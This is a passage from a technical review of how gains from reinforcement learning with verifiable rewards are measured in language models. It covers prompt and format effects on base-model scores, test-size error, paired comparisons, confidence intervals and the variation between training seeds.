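Switching to the prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues closed 12.2 of the 14.9 points between the two starting scores. Better formatting could explain about 9 of those 12.2 points. Under the default prompt, the score was 49.4% and the extraction rate was 78.9%, so 62.6% of the extracted answers were right. If that share had stayed the same while extraction rose to 93.1%, the score would have been 58.3%.

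Formatting explains much less of the effect of the "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text that typesetters use, about 3 of 19.4 points by the same calculation. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports the placeholder result separately and leaves open whether it is a feature or a bug. Other random prompts did not always help.

Shao and colleagues then trained the model with each prompt and tested it with the same one. The runs with the first three prompts in the table reached similar scores, although they had started almost 14 points apart. Starting with a better prompt therefore mostly reduced the gain, much as Chandak and colleagues had assumed. But these were new training runs, so they don't show how the original trained models would have scored with another prompt. The team has since released models, so this can now be tested.

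The right starting score also depends on the question. A score of 49.4% is reasonable for measuring what training changed under Qwen's default prompt. Measuring what training adds beyond a better prompt requires giving the base model a good prompt too. Against the 68.8% from the placeholder text, random rewards gained 2.0 points and true rewards gained 9.7. That standard is harsh, because few people would try such a prompt, and picking the best of five prompts on the test itself favours the untrained model.

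### When the error cancels

A wrong starting score does much less harm when the question is which of two rewards is better. If the base model in the running example really scored 46% instead of 40%, the gains would fall from 7 and 9 points to 1 and 3, but their difference would stay the same:

> (49 − 40) − (47 − 40) = (49 − 46) − (47 − 46) = 2

In *Spurious Rewards*, true rewards beat random rewards by 7.7 points, and that gap stays the same however the starting score is measured. Wang and colleagues claimed that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem works about as well as training it on 1,209. Both runs reached 73.6% on MATH-500, and a higher measured starting score would not change that comparison.

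The error doesn't cancel if only one reward teaches the format that the test expects. Suppose reward A comes from a judge model that accepts an answer anywhere in the text, while reward B comes from a program that requires the answer to be in a box. B can then score 2 points higher on the test just because its model boxes 98% of its answers and A's model boxes 94%, as in the first table. Reporting the share of extracted answers for each arm would reveal this, but remeasuring the base model would not, because the problem is in the trained models' scores. If the team has saved the answers, it can also rescore them with a more tolerant program. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend one that recognises equivalent expressions, so that 1/2 and 0.5 both count.

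### Separating format from the rest

Another check is to train an extra arm that gets a reward only for correct formatting. Wang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

| | MATH-500 | Average of six maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Format reward only | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| Correctness reward on one problem | 73.6% | 35.7% |

The format reward alone produced 29.0 of the 37.6 points gained on MATH-500. The abstract of the published version now gives the gains beyond the format reward's, 8.6 points on MATH-500 and 7.0 on the six-test average, next to the headline figures. In another run, Wang and colleagues dropped the outcome reward and kept only a term that encourages varied token choices. The MATH-500 score still rose by 27.4 points, which again suggests that the starting score greatly understated what the model could do.

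Training with a format-only reward can also strengthen other habits that happen to work, so it does not perfectly isolate the effect of formatting. The 8.6 points are therefore best read as the advantage of rewarding correctness over rewarding format.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) added the same control to *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, another of the seven papers. Their reward is higher when the model is more certain of its token choices, so it needs no answer key. In the June 2025 revision, this reward beat the format reward on MATH-500 for all six models, by 0.9 to 5.4 points. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the format reward was slightly ahead for three of the six. The largest difference was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 27.0% with the confidence reward and 15.6% with the format reward. For every benchmark except GSM8K, the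 models trained on the test questions without the answers, so those results show how well a model adapts to a known test.

The starting scores in this revision look sound. For three Qwen models that Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested, the MATH-500 scores differ from theirs by less than a point. One sentence, probably left over from an earlier version, still puts the maths-specialised models at or near zero before training, which contradicts the revision's own table.

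Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with random rewards. That model scored within half a point of the format-only arm on all five tests, so either control would have led to the same conclusion about the confidence reward.

### Testing published models again

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the released weights of many trained models alongside their base models. They used the same hardware and software throughout, gave each model a suitable prompt and tuned its sampling settings. Because scores on small tests vary a lot between sampling runs, they averaged ten runs on AIME and three on MATH-500.

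| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (base) | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7% | 10.7% | 76.9% |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% | 76.5% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |

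R1-Distill-1.5B is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Most of the models trained from it showed no significant improvement. The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for the Open-RS models on several tests disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues say only DeepScaleR had robust gains and call FastCuRL's modest. The evidence for that distinction is weak, since the two differ mainly on AIME 2025, by 3.3 points, or one problem out of 30.

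The three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, improved by 12 to 15 points on MATH-500 but hardly at all on AIME 2025. One likely reason R1-Distill gained less is that its fine-tuning had already taught it how to present an answer, so reinforcement learning had less to fix.

Standard conditions don't remove this problem. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% on MATH-500 in the same evaluation. Wang and colleagues measured 3.2%, then raised the score to 43.6% by training the model on a single problem. A model can't learn that much mathematics from one problem, so both initial scores must have greatly understated what it could already do. A significant gain over a base model under standard conditions can therefore still come largely from changes in how the model presents its answers.

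Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning usually beats reinforcement learning from a base model. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores higher on MATH-500, at 82.9%, but its 15.7% on AIME 2024 is lower than the scores of all three models in the table. According to Shao and colleagues, Alibaba also trained it with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two methods.

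### Errors in the trained score

A gain can also look too large because the trained model's score is too high. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared published scores of trained models with their own measurements. They used one verifier and one family of prompts, and averaged 32 answers per problem. These are some of their results:

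| Model and test | Published | Standardised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3, AIME 2024 | 46.70% | 30.94% | +15.76 |
| STILL-3, AIME 2024 | 39.33% | 31.46% | +7.87 |
| DeepScaleR, AIME 2024 | 43.10% | 38.54% | +4.56 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 50.00% | 51.56% | −1.56 |
| Polaris-7B, AMC 2023 | 89.00% | 93.59% | −4.59 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AMC 2023 | 79.29% | 85.70% | −6.41 |

For Open-RS3, Hochlehnert and colleagues independently measured 29.7%, close to the 30.94% here, so the published 46.70% is very probably too high. But in 6 of the 14 comparisons that Tu and colleagues list, the standardised score was higher than the published one, so the errors don't always favour the trained models. Published scores were too high mainly on AIME 2024, where they exceeded the standardised scores by an average of 5.2 points across seven models. In the other seven comparisons, they were 0.8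 points lower on average.

Tu and colleagues warn that these differences have several causes, because the published scores came from different prompts, sampling settings and ways of counting. They therefore treat the table as evidence of how much scores depend on the evaluation, not of exaggeration in any particular paper.

### Equal numbers of attempts

One of the causes they discuss is that some papers allow the trained model more attempts than the base model. The effect depends on the score, because extra attempts raise pass@k but not, on average, avg@k. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@8 is

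> 1 − 0.7^8 = 94%

Comparing pass@8 after training with pass@1 before it would show a gain of 64 points even if the model had not changed. Taking the most common of several answers can also raise a score, so this method also requires the same number of attempts for both models. The limit on answer length should be the same too, or at least high enough that neither model reaches it.

Even when both models get the same number of attempts, the gain depends on that number. Tu and colleagues recommend plotting both models' scores against the number of attempts. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that on AIME 2024, DeepScaleR led its base model by 9.0 points with one attempt each, by 0.6 with five and by 0.2 with ten.

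## How much of a score difference comes from the test itself?

Suppose both models in the running example had suitable prompts and equal numbers of attempts, and they scored 47% and 49%. These scores still come from a limited number of problems and sampled answers. The gap could grow, vanish or change sign with other problems of the same kind, or with new answers to the same problems. Retraining the models would add further variation, but the gap is uncertain even without retraining.

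### Two sources of error

A model that samples its tokens at random has some probability of solving each problem, perhaps 0.9 for one and 0.1 for another. The test score estimates the average of these probabilities over all problems of the kind that the test represents. The estimate can be too high because the test happens to contain easy problems or because the model happened to sample good answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two errors for a test of n independently chosen problems with K sampled answers each:

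> variance of the mean score = between-problem variance / n + within-problem variance / (n × K)

The between-problem variance measures how much the model's success probability varies between problems. The within-problem variance is the average of p × (1 − p), where p is the success probability on one problem. Problems that the model always or never solves add nothing to the within-problem variance. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which is roughly the typical difference between a measured score and the true one.

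Only the second term contains K, so more samples per problem can't reduce the first. If the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the between-problem variance is 1/12 and the within-problem variance is 1/6. Sampling two answers per problem instead of one then lowers the total variance by a third, and sampling four lowers it by half. Unlimited sampling can't lower it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of problems halves both terms.

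Setting the temperature to zero makes answers repeatable, but it doesn't necessarily make the score more precise. On true/false questions with the same even spread of probabilities, a model that always gives its likelier answer solves every problem where p was above 0.5 and none of the others. The within-problem variance falls to zero, but the between-problem variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is therefore the same as with one randomly sampled answer per problem, and drawing more samples no longer reduces it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar trade-off when comparing models on a code-reasoning test. Between-problem noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and sampling noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

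### Thirty problems and five hundred

With one answer per problem, the two variances add up to score × (1 − score), which gives a simple formula:

> standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / n)

AIME has 30 problems a year, so one answer is worth 3.3 points. At a score of 30%, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 0.084, or 8.4 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 14% to 46%. A test with 500 problems, about 17 times as many, has a standard error of 2.0 points at the same score, about a quarter of AIME's. Its 95% interval runs from 26% to 34%.

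Published intervals show the same contrast. *STEPS* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scores 76.3% on AIME 2024, with an interval from 62.5% to 87.9%, and 96.8% on MATH-500, with an interval from 95.5% to 98.0%. The second interval is narrower partly because MATH-500 has more problems and partly because scores near 100% vary less.

### How much scores vary between runs

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much scores vary with the sampling seed. They tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (40 problems) and MATH-500, running each test with 20 seeds. They report a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 points.

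The 15 points seem to be the distance between the best and worst runs, since a caption describes the variation as "up to" 15 points. They can't be a standard deviation. The score on 30 independent right-or-wrong answers has a standard deviation of at most √(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 points, and the limit for 40 answers is 7.9. In the same paper's results table, the standard deviations over ten AIME 2024 runs mostly lie between 3 and 7 points and never exceed 8.9. Among 20 runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the distance between best and worst averages about 15. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a related training method, also reports that two seeds can differ by 15 points. Using 15 as the standard deviation would overstate the sampling noise about threefold.

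Even if the smaller figure is right and single AIME runs have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, two runs of the same model will differ by 10 points or more about one time in seven, and a gap that large could be mistaken for a real difference.

Besides temperature, Hochlehnert and colleagues varied top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, and average scores changed by up to 8 points. They also ran the same models on five computer clusters. On AIME 2024, scores differed between clusters by up to 8 points for one of the Open-RS models and 6 points for R1-Distill-7B. Tiny rounding differences between machines can change which of two almost equally likely tokens a model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Some of the 8-point difference between clusters is probably sampling luck. If each cluster's score averages ten runs whose scores have a standard deviation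 of 6 points, the best and worst of five identical clusters would still differ by about 4 points.

The effect of evaluation software is less certain. Two programs both gave R1-Distill-1.5B a score of 26.6% on AIME 2024, but they gave another model, S1.1-7B, 22.2% and 17.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues say such differences are generally 1 to 2 points, though this one is 4.5. With only three runs behind each score, chance could explain the gap. If both reward designs are tested on the same machines with the same software, a difference in setup can't explain a difference in their scores.

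For small tests, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running at least ten sampling seeds and reporting the mean and standard deviation. Averaging ten runs divides the sampling error by √10, or about 3.2. *ReasonBENCH*, a suite for repeated testing, supports this advice, since variation between runs across six benchmarks was often large enough to change how models and methods ranked.

### These problems or new ones?

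Repeated runs use the same problems, so their spread leaves out the error due to the choice of problems. The results for R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024 give a rough estimate of that error. The model's average score was 28.7%, for which the formula gives a total standard error of 8.26 points with one answer per problem. The standard deviation between runs was 4.8 points, which leaves a standard error of √(8.26² − 4.8²) = 6.7 points due to the choice of problems.

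| Answers per problem | Error from sampling | Error from the choice of problems | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 32 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

Many RLVR papers now average over 32 answers per AIME problem. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) does so, citing the small size of such tests. Averaging removes most of the error from sampling answers, but the score still depends on only 30 problems.

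Which column matters depends on the claim. The sampling error is enough if a team only wants to know how well its model does on these 30 problems, but a claim that the model is good at competition mathematics needs the total error. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, distinguishes these two targets and warns that treating all n × K answers as independent gives the wrong error for both. For ten answers to each of 30 problems, that shortcut gives √(0.287 × 0.713 / 300), or 2.6 points, when the correct error is 1.5 points for the same problems and 6.9 for new ones. Ye cites work on code evaluation that found errors of similar size, with intervals about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed problems and half as wide as they should be for new ones.

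Claims about rewards are nearly always meant to apply to new problems, not just those in a test such as AIME 2024. Wang therefore objects to error bars based only on repeated runs, because they don't show how much the result depends on the choice of problems. The same objection applies to plots of two training curves. One curve may stay above the other for hundreds of steps, but every point comes from the same problems, so the lead may still depend on which problems those are.

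The spread of a few total scores is a poor estimate even of the sampling error alone. Calculating the variance of the answers within each problem and averaging it over problems gives a better estimate. In Wang's example with 100 problems and five runs, the estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the within-problem estimate.

### Problems that share a source

The variance formula assumes that problems are chosen independently, which is often untrue of generated tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied GSM-Symbolic, a test that turns each school-level maths problem into a template and fills it in many ways. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and scored one small Qwen model on each set. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates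 with ten variants each. A model that solves one variant usually solves the others, so further variants add little information.

A standard approximation gives the cost of taking m problems from each source:

> factor by which the variance grows = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between scores on problems from the same source. Qiu estimated it at 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, so using ten variants per template multiplies the variance by 7.7. As a result, 100 such problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation was much weaker, typically about 0.03, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects.

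Teams that test on freshly generated problems to avoid contamination should therefore count templates as well as problems. Statistical software can compute clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation between problems from the same source, such as a template or a reading passage. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that clustered standard errors were three times as large as ordinary ones. This correction needs many sources. With ten templates, Qiu's intervals based on resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time.

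### Comparing the models problem by problem

The total error of 6.9 points applies to one model's score. For a difference between two models, much of the error cancels if both answer the same problems, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. With K answers per problem from each model, the variance is

> variance of (B − A) = (V_A + V_B − 2 × Cov) / n + (W_A + W_B) / (n × K)

V is a model's between-problem variance, and W is its within-problem variance. Cov is the covariance of the two models' success probabilities, which is positive when the same problems are easy for both. The second term has no covariance because the models sample their answers independently.

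A test with five problems shows the effect:

| Problem | Score of A | Score of B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.56 | +0.06 |
| Variance | 0.170 | 0.163 | 0.003 |

If the models had answered different problems, the variance of the gap would be (0.170 + 0.163) / 5 and its standard error 26 points. But they answered the same problems, and their scores have a covariance of 0.165, so the variance of the per-problem difference is 0.170 + 0.163 − 2 × 0.165 = 0.003. The standard error of the paired difference is √(0.003 / 5), or 2.4 points. In practice, one can skip estimating the separate terms and instead subtract the scores problem by problem, take the standard deviation of the differences and divide it by √n. The differences already include the remaining sampling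 noise.

Wang measured how much pairing scores by problem helps for more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one answer per problem, the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single model's score. An unpaired comparison of two similar models has a standard error about 1.4 times as large. Combining pairing with averaging over several answers per problem helps more. Pairing cancels much of the between-problem error, so most of what remains is sampling noise, which more answers per problem reduce. On MATH-500, the between-problem part of the paired standard error was usually less than half the sampling part.

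Only about a sixth of the score difference came from the test itself when Wang compared two training runs from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified. This is the closest case to a comparison of rewards. With one answer per problem, one run led the other by 1.7 standard errors. The lead grew to 3.5 standard errors after Wang averaged each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints.

### Intervals for small tests

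The bootstrap gives an interval for a paired difference without a variance formula. One draws n problems from the test with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the difference on this new set. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences form the interval. Both models must be scored on the same redrawn problems each time, or the benefit of pairing is lost.

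Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, with 16 answers to each of 120 AIME problems from four years of the exam. They tested a hybrid that samples from a base model but, wherever the base model and its RL-trained version prefer different tokens, uses the RL-trained version's choice. They compared it with the base model made to start every answer with "Alright". The hybrid scored 5.2 points higher, with an interval from 3.1 to 7.6 points, so four years of problems were enough to establish a difference of 5 points.

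Zhang and colleagues also counted the problems on which each model did better, which allows a quick check called the sign test:

> z = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses)

The hybrid did better than the plain base model on 47 problems and worse on 4, which gives a z of 6.0. It did better than the RL-trained model on 18 problems and worse on 22, which gives a z of −0.6, well within the range of −1.96 to 1.96 that chance normally produces. The test ignores the size of each difference, so it can miss a large advantage on a few problems.

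Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an ordinary mean score on a large test, where an interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the mean works well. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using such intervals with fewer than a few hundred problems. If a model solves all 30 AIME problems, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it solves two, the interval runs from −2% to 16%. The bootstrap doesn't help when the model solves all 30, because every redrawn set also has a perfect score.

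Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests for models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 problems, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval, did better for single scores. The Wilson interval includes every possible true score θ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 × √(θ × (1 − θ) / n) of θ, where n is the number of problems. It runs from 89% to 100% for 30 correct answers out of 30, and from 17% to 48% for 9 out of 30. The Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, runs from 89% to almost 100% for 30 out of 30. Both methods assume one answer per problem, so entering 300 answers to 30 problems would repeat the error that Ye describes.

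Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian method they tried for paired comparisons on small tests fell well short of the intended coverage. They recommend a Bayesian model of the correlation between the two models' answers, and consider a simpler Bayesian method that ignores the pairing a reasonable alternative, though its intervals are wider. Their main simulation favoured the paired method because it generated the data from that method's own assumptions. In further simulations with other assumptions, the paired method generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation. But the shortfall of 2.5 percentage points at 100 problems is minor compared with the effect of leaving out the between-problem error, which made the interval for R1-Distill-1.5B more than four times too narrow with ten answers per problem.

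### The 2-point lead

Wang's measurements give a rough idea of how precisely a test can measure the gap between 47% and 49%. With one answer per problem, the paired variance is about 0.47 × 0.53 = 0.25 per problem. The other two rows of the table divide this variance according to Wang's ratios and then reduce the sampling part by a factor of 16. The last column gives the number of problems at which a true 2-point difference would have an 80% chance of being statistically significant:

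> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance per problem / 0.02²

| Testing | Standard error, 30 problems | Standard error, 500 problems | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem | 9.1 points | 2.2 points | 4,900 |
| 16 answers, between-problem part half the sampling part | 4.6 points | 1.1 points | 1,200 |
| 16 answers, between-problem part a sixth of the sampling part | 2.7 points | 0.7 points | 430 |

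(Miller's own example of this calculation, for a 3-point difference, arrives at 969 problems. It uses a variance of 1/9 where its assumptions give 1/12, so the answer should be about 727.)

AIME can't show which model is better under any of these conditions. With one answer per problem, its scores move in steps of 3.3 points, so scores of 47% and 49% can't occur. On a 500-problem test with one answer each, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from −2.4 to +6.4 points. This interval includes zero, but it also includes a lead of 6 points, so it isn't evidence that the models are equally good.

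With 16 answers per problem, the interval shrinks to between −0.2 and +4.2 points under the second row's assumption and to between +0.7 and +3.3 under the third's. So whether the lead is significant depends on how similarly the two models perform on each problem, which the team can calculate from its own results. A clear lead would show that this model trained with B is better than this model trained with A, but another pair of training runs might give a different result.

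## How much do repeated training runs with the same reward differ?

In the running example, the model trained with reward A scored 47% and the model trained with reward B scored 49%. Suppose the team trains a second model with reward A, changes nothing else, and gets 49%. B's lead is then no larger than the gap between two runs with the same reward. A bigger test would not have revealed this, because it would only have measured the original two models more precisely.

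### Why identical settings give different models

A training run shuffles the training problems randomly and samples every token of every rollout. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, some of those weights also start at random values. The training seed is the number that fixes these random choices.

Reinforcement learning can amplify small differences between runs because the model learns from its own answers. For example, a lucky rollout in one run might solve a hard problem at step 3. The update makes later rollouts more likely to use the same approach, which training then strengthens further. If no rollout solves the problem in another run, its rollouts for that problem produce no update, and the approach may never appear.

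Reusing a seed does not guarantee the same model, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each addition rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 plus 0.008 rounds to 1.01. GPUs may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. The resulting differences can change a sampled token, as in testing, but in training the changed answer also affects the next update.

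In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with plain GRPO twice, using the same seed (42) and settings. On 90 AIME problems, the two models scored 7.6% and 7.7% on pass@1, but 41.7% and 37.8% on pass@128. Some of the pass@128 gap may be test noise, since one lucky answer to a hard problem can raise the score by up to 1.1 points.

On a fixed set of test problems, the two sources of variation combine as follows:

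> variance of an arm's mean score = training variance / R + sampling variance / (R × n × K)

R is the number of training runs, n the number of test problems and K the number of answers sampled per problem. Increasing K shrinks only the second term. With a single run, the first term keeps its full size, and the team cannot estimate it from that run's test answers.

### A lead that changes sign

The main comparison in the same study shows how this can mislead. GRPO gives every correct rollout in a group the same advantage, so an approach that appears in four rollouts gets four times as much credit as one that appears once. To give rare approaches more weight, Cao and colleagues sort the correct rollouts into clusters by the operations and phrases they contain, such as a square root or "Case 1". They weight each rollout by its cluster's size to the power −0.8, then scale the weights to average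 1. If seven correct rollouts form clusters of 4, 2 and 1, their weights are 0.67, 1.16 and 2.02 before a further step, which raises all the weights when the lowest is below 1.05. The method changes the advantages, not the reward, but comparing it with GRPO raises the same statistical problem.

They trained both methods with three seeds and sampled 256 answers to each of the 90 problems:

| Training seed | GRPO, pass@1 | New method, pass@1 | Lead | GRPO, pass@256 | New method, pass@256 | Lead |
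|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (main) | 7.6% | 8.6% | +1.0 | 47.8% | 52.2% | +4.4 |
| 7 | 8.4% | 8.3% | −0.1 | 43.3% | 46.7% | +3.4 |
| 123 | 8.7% | 8.2% | −0.5 | 44.4% | 46.7% | +2.3 |
| Mean | 8.2% | 8.4% | +0.1 | 45.2% | 48.5% | +3.4 |

The new method led GRPO in pass@1 with the main seed, but GRPO came out ahead with both of the other seeds. For the main seed, Cao and colleagues compared the two models problem by problem and found that the new method gave 2.52 more correct answers out of 256 on average, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 1.14 to 4.09. That is a lead of 1.0 percentage points, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.6. The interval is a reasonable description of those two trained models, but it doesn't show how the methods would compare in another pair of runs.

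Each score averages 23,040 test answers, which keeps the sampling error in pass@1 below 0.2 points. The three GRPO runs have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so nearly all of their variation comes from training, and more test answers would hardly have reduced it.

The evidence for pass@256 is stronger, because the new method leads with all three seeds. If the methods were equally good, all three seeds would still favour the same method one time in four. But the leads are similar in size, and a 95% interval for their mean runs from 0.8 to 6.0 points. The new method also led by 3.4 points in a single pair of runs with a Llama model. Cao and colleagues conclude that the benefit is most reliable when the model gets many attempts, and their data support that. Their headline gain of 4.4 points is probably too high, though, because it comes from the most favourable of the three seeds.

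The paper's experiments on individual components are less convincing because each variant had only one run. One variant assigned correct rollouts to clusters at random. Averaged over pass@k for k up to 128, it scored 34.1%, compared with 36.2% for the real clusters. This 2.1-point gap is weak evidence that sorting by approach matters, because the two plain GRPO runs with seed 42 differed by 2.4 points on the same measure (35.0% and 32.6%).

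### How large the variation is

Researchers documented this problem well before large-scale reinforcement learning for language models. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated robot ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues found that conclusions drawn from a few runs on Atari games often changed under more careful statistical analysis. Estimates of this variation for language models are more recent, and most use three to five runs.

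In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to carry out programming tasks in a terminal. Three runs were near-replicates. They used the same starting model, reward and tasks, but the team saved the weights at different steps and describes one run as using a different learning rate. The runs averaged 21.7%, 21.2% and 19.7% over three benchmarks. To separate training noise from test noise, the team also tested one of the models twice, and its two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks. The published standard errors imply about 0.9 points of test noise in each average. The three averages have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so test noise may account for most of the 2-point range.

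That range is useful for interpreting their comparison of eight sources of training tasks. The best source scored 21.7% and the runner-up 17.4%. The 21.7% comes from the best of the three near-replicates. Using the mean of all three, 20.9%, cuts the lead from 4.3 to 3.5 points, which is still larger than the range. The sources ranked third to seventh are all within 1.1 points of one another, so their order could easily change in another set of runs.

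In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. They ran five seeds for each of three methods, two of them based on reinforcement learning. Their own method averaged 42.8% over seven question sets and the other reinforcement learning method averaged 40.4%, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. With five runs per method, the standard error of the difference is 0.8 × √(2/5), or 0.5 points, so the lead of 2.4 points is almost five standard errors. The third method, which learns from a much larger model's answers, averaged 42.9%, too close to their own method's score to tell from these runs which is better.

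*The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with a version that adds a bonus for correct answers, with a larger bonus for those the model rarely produces. Across three seeds per arm, the standard deviation of the average score on six maths benchmarks was 0.4 to 0.6 points.

The largest estimate comes from supervised training on example answers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 Greek questions. The models always chose their most likely token, so random sampling during the test can't explain the gap. The researchers had already drawn five conclusions about data and training recipes, all from differences smaller than this 7.7-point range.

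| Study | Training | Outcome | Runs | Spread, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raoof and colleagues | RL, 8B | Average of three agent benchmarks | 3 near-replicates | Range 2.0 |
| Khatri and colleagues | RL, 8B | Fitted asymptote on maths problems | 3 | Within 1.5 |
| Ma and colleagues | RL, 3B | Average of seven question sets | 5 per method | SD 0.8 |
| Ma and colleagues | RL, 3B | Bamboogle, 125 questions | 5 per method | SD 2.6 to 2.8 |
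| Fu and colleagues | RL, 1.5B and 7B | Average of six maths benchmarks | 3 per arm | SD 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Cao and colleagues | RL, 7B | AIME pass@1 | 3 per arm | SD 0.2 and 0.6 |
| Cao and colleagues | RL, 7B | AIME pass@256 | 3 per arm | SD 2.3 and 3.2 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised, 35B | Average of Greek maths, commonsense and logic | 3 | SD 4.4, range 7.7 |

RL stands for reinforcement learning and SD for standard deviation. For three runs, the range is typically about 1.7 times the standard deviation. Khatri and colleagues used their three runs to set the 0.02 margin they require before treating two asymptotes as different.

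Much of the contrast comes from the outcome being measured. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the two reinforcement learning methods had standard deviations of at most 1 point on the three sets of single-step questions, each with more than 3,000 questions, but 2.6 and 2.8 points on Bamboogle. Averaging over sets reduces the noise, but the average still had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, compared with the roughly 0.5 expected if scores on different sets varied independently. A run that does well on one set therefore tends to do well on others, which suggests that some seeds produce generally better models.

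In the Greek experiment, the weak run failed to write its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. Other outcomes varied little between runs. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length was between 132 and 152 words. A reward comparison that measures behaviour may therefore need far fewer or far more runs than one that measures accuracy, so the variation has to be measured for the specific outcome being compared.

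### How many runs a comparison needs

If each arm has n runs, and scores within an arm have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two means has a standard error of σ × √(2/n). The number of runs needed to detect a true lead of Δ follows from this:

> n = 2 × (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × σ² / Δ²

Here α is the accepted risk of finding a difference where there is none, and β is the accepted risk of missing a real one. At 5% significance and 80% power (a β of 20%), the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. An observed lead counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the observed lead to exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true lead must be 0.84 standard errors above it.

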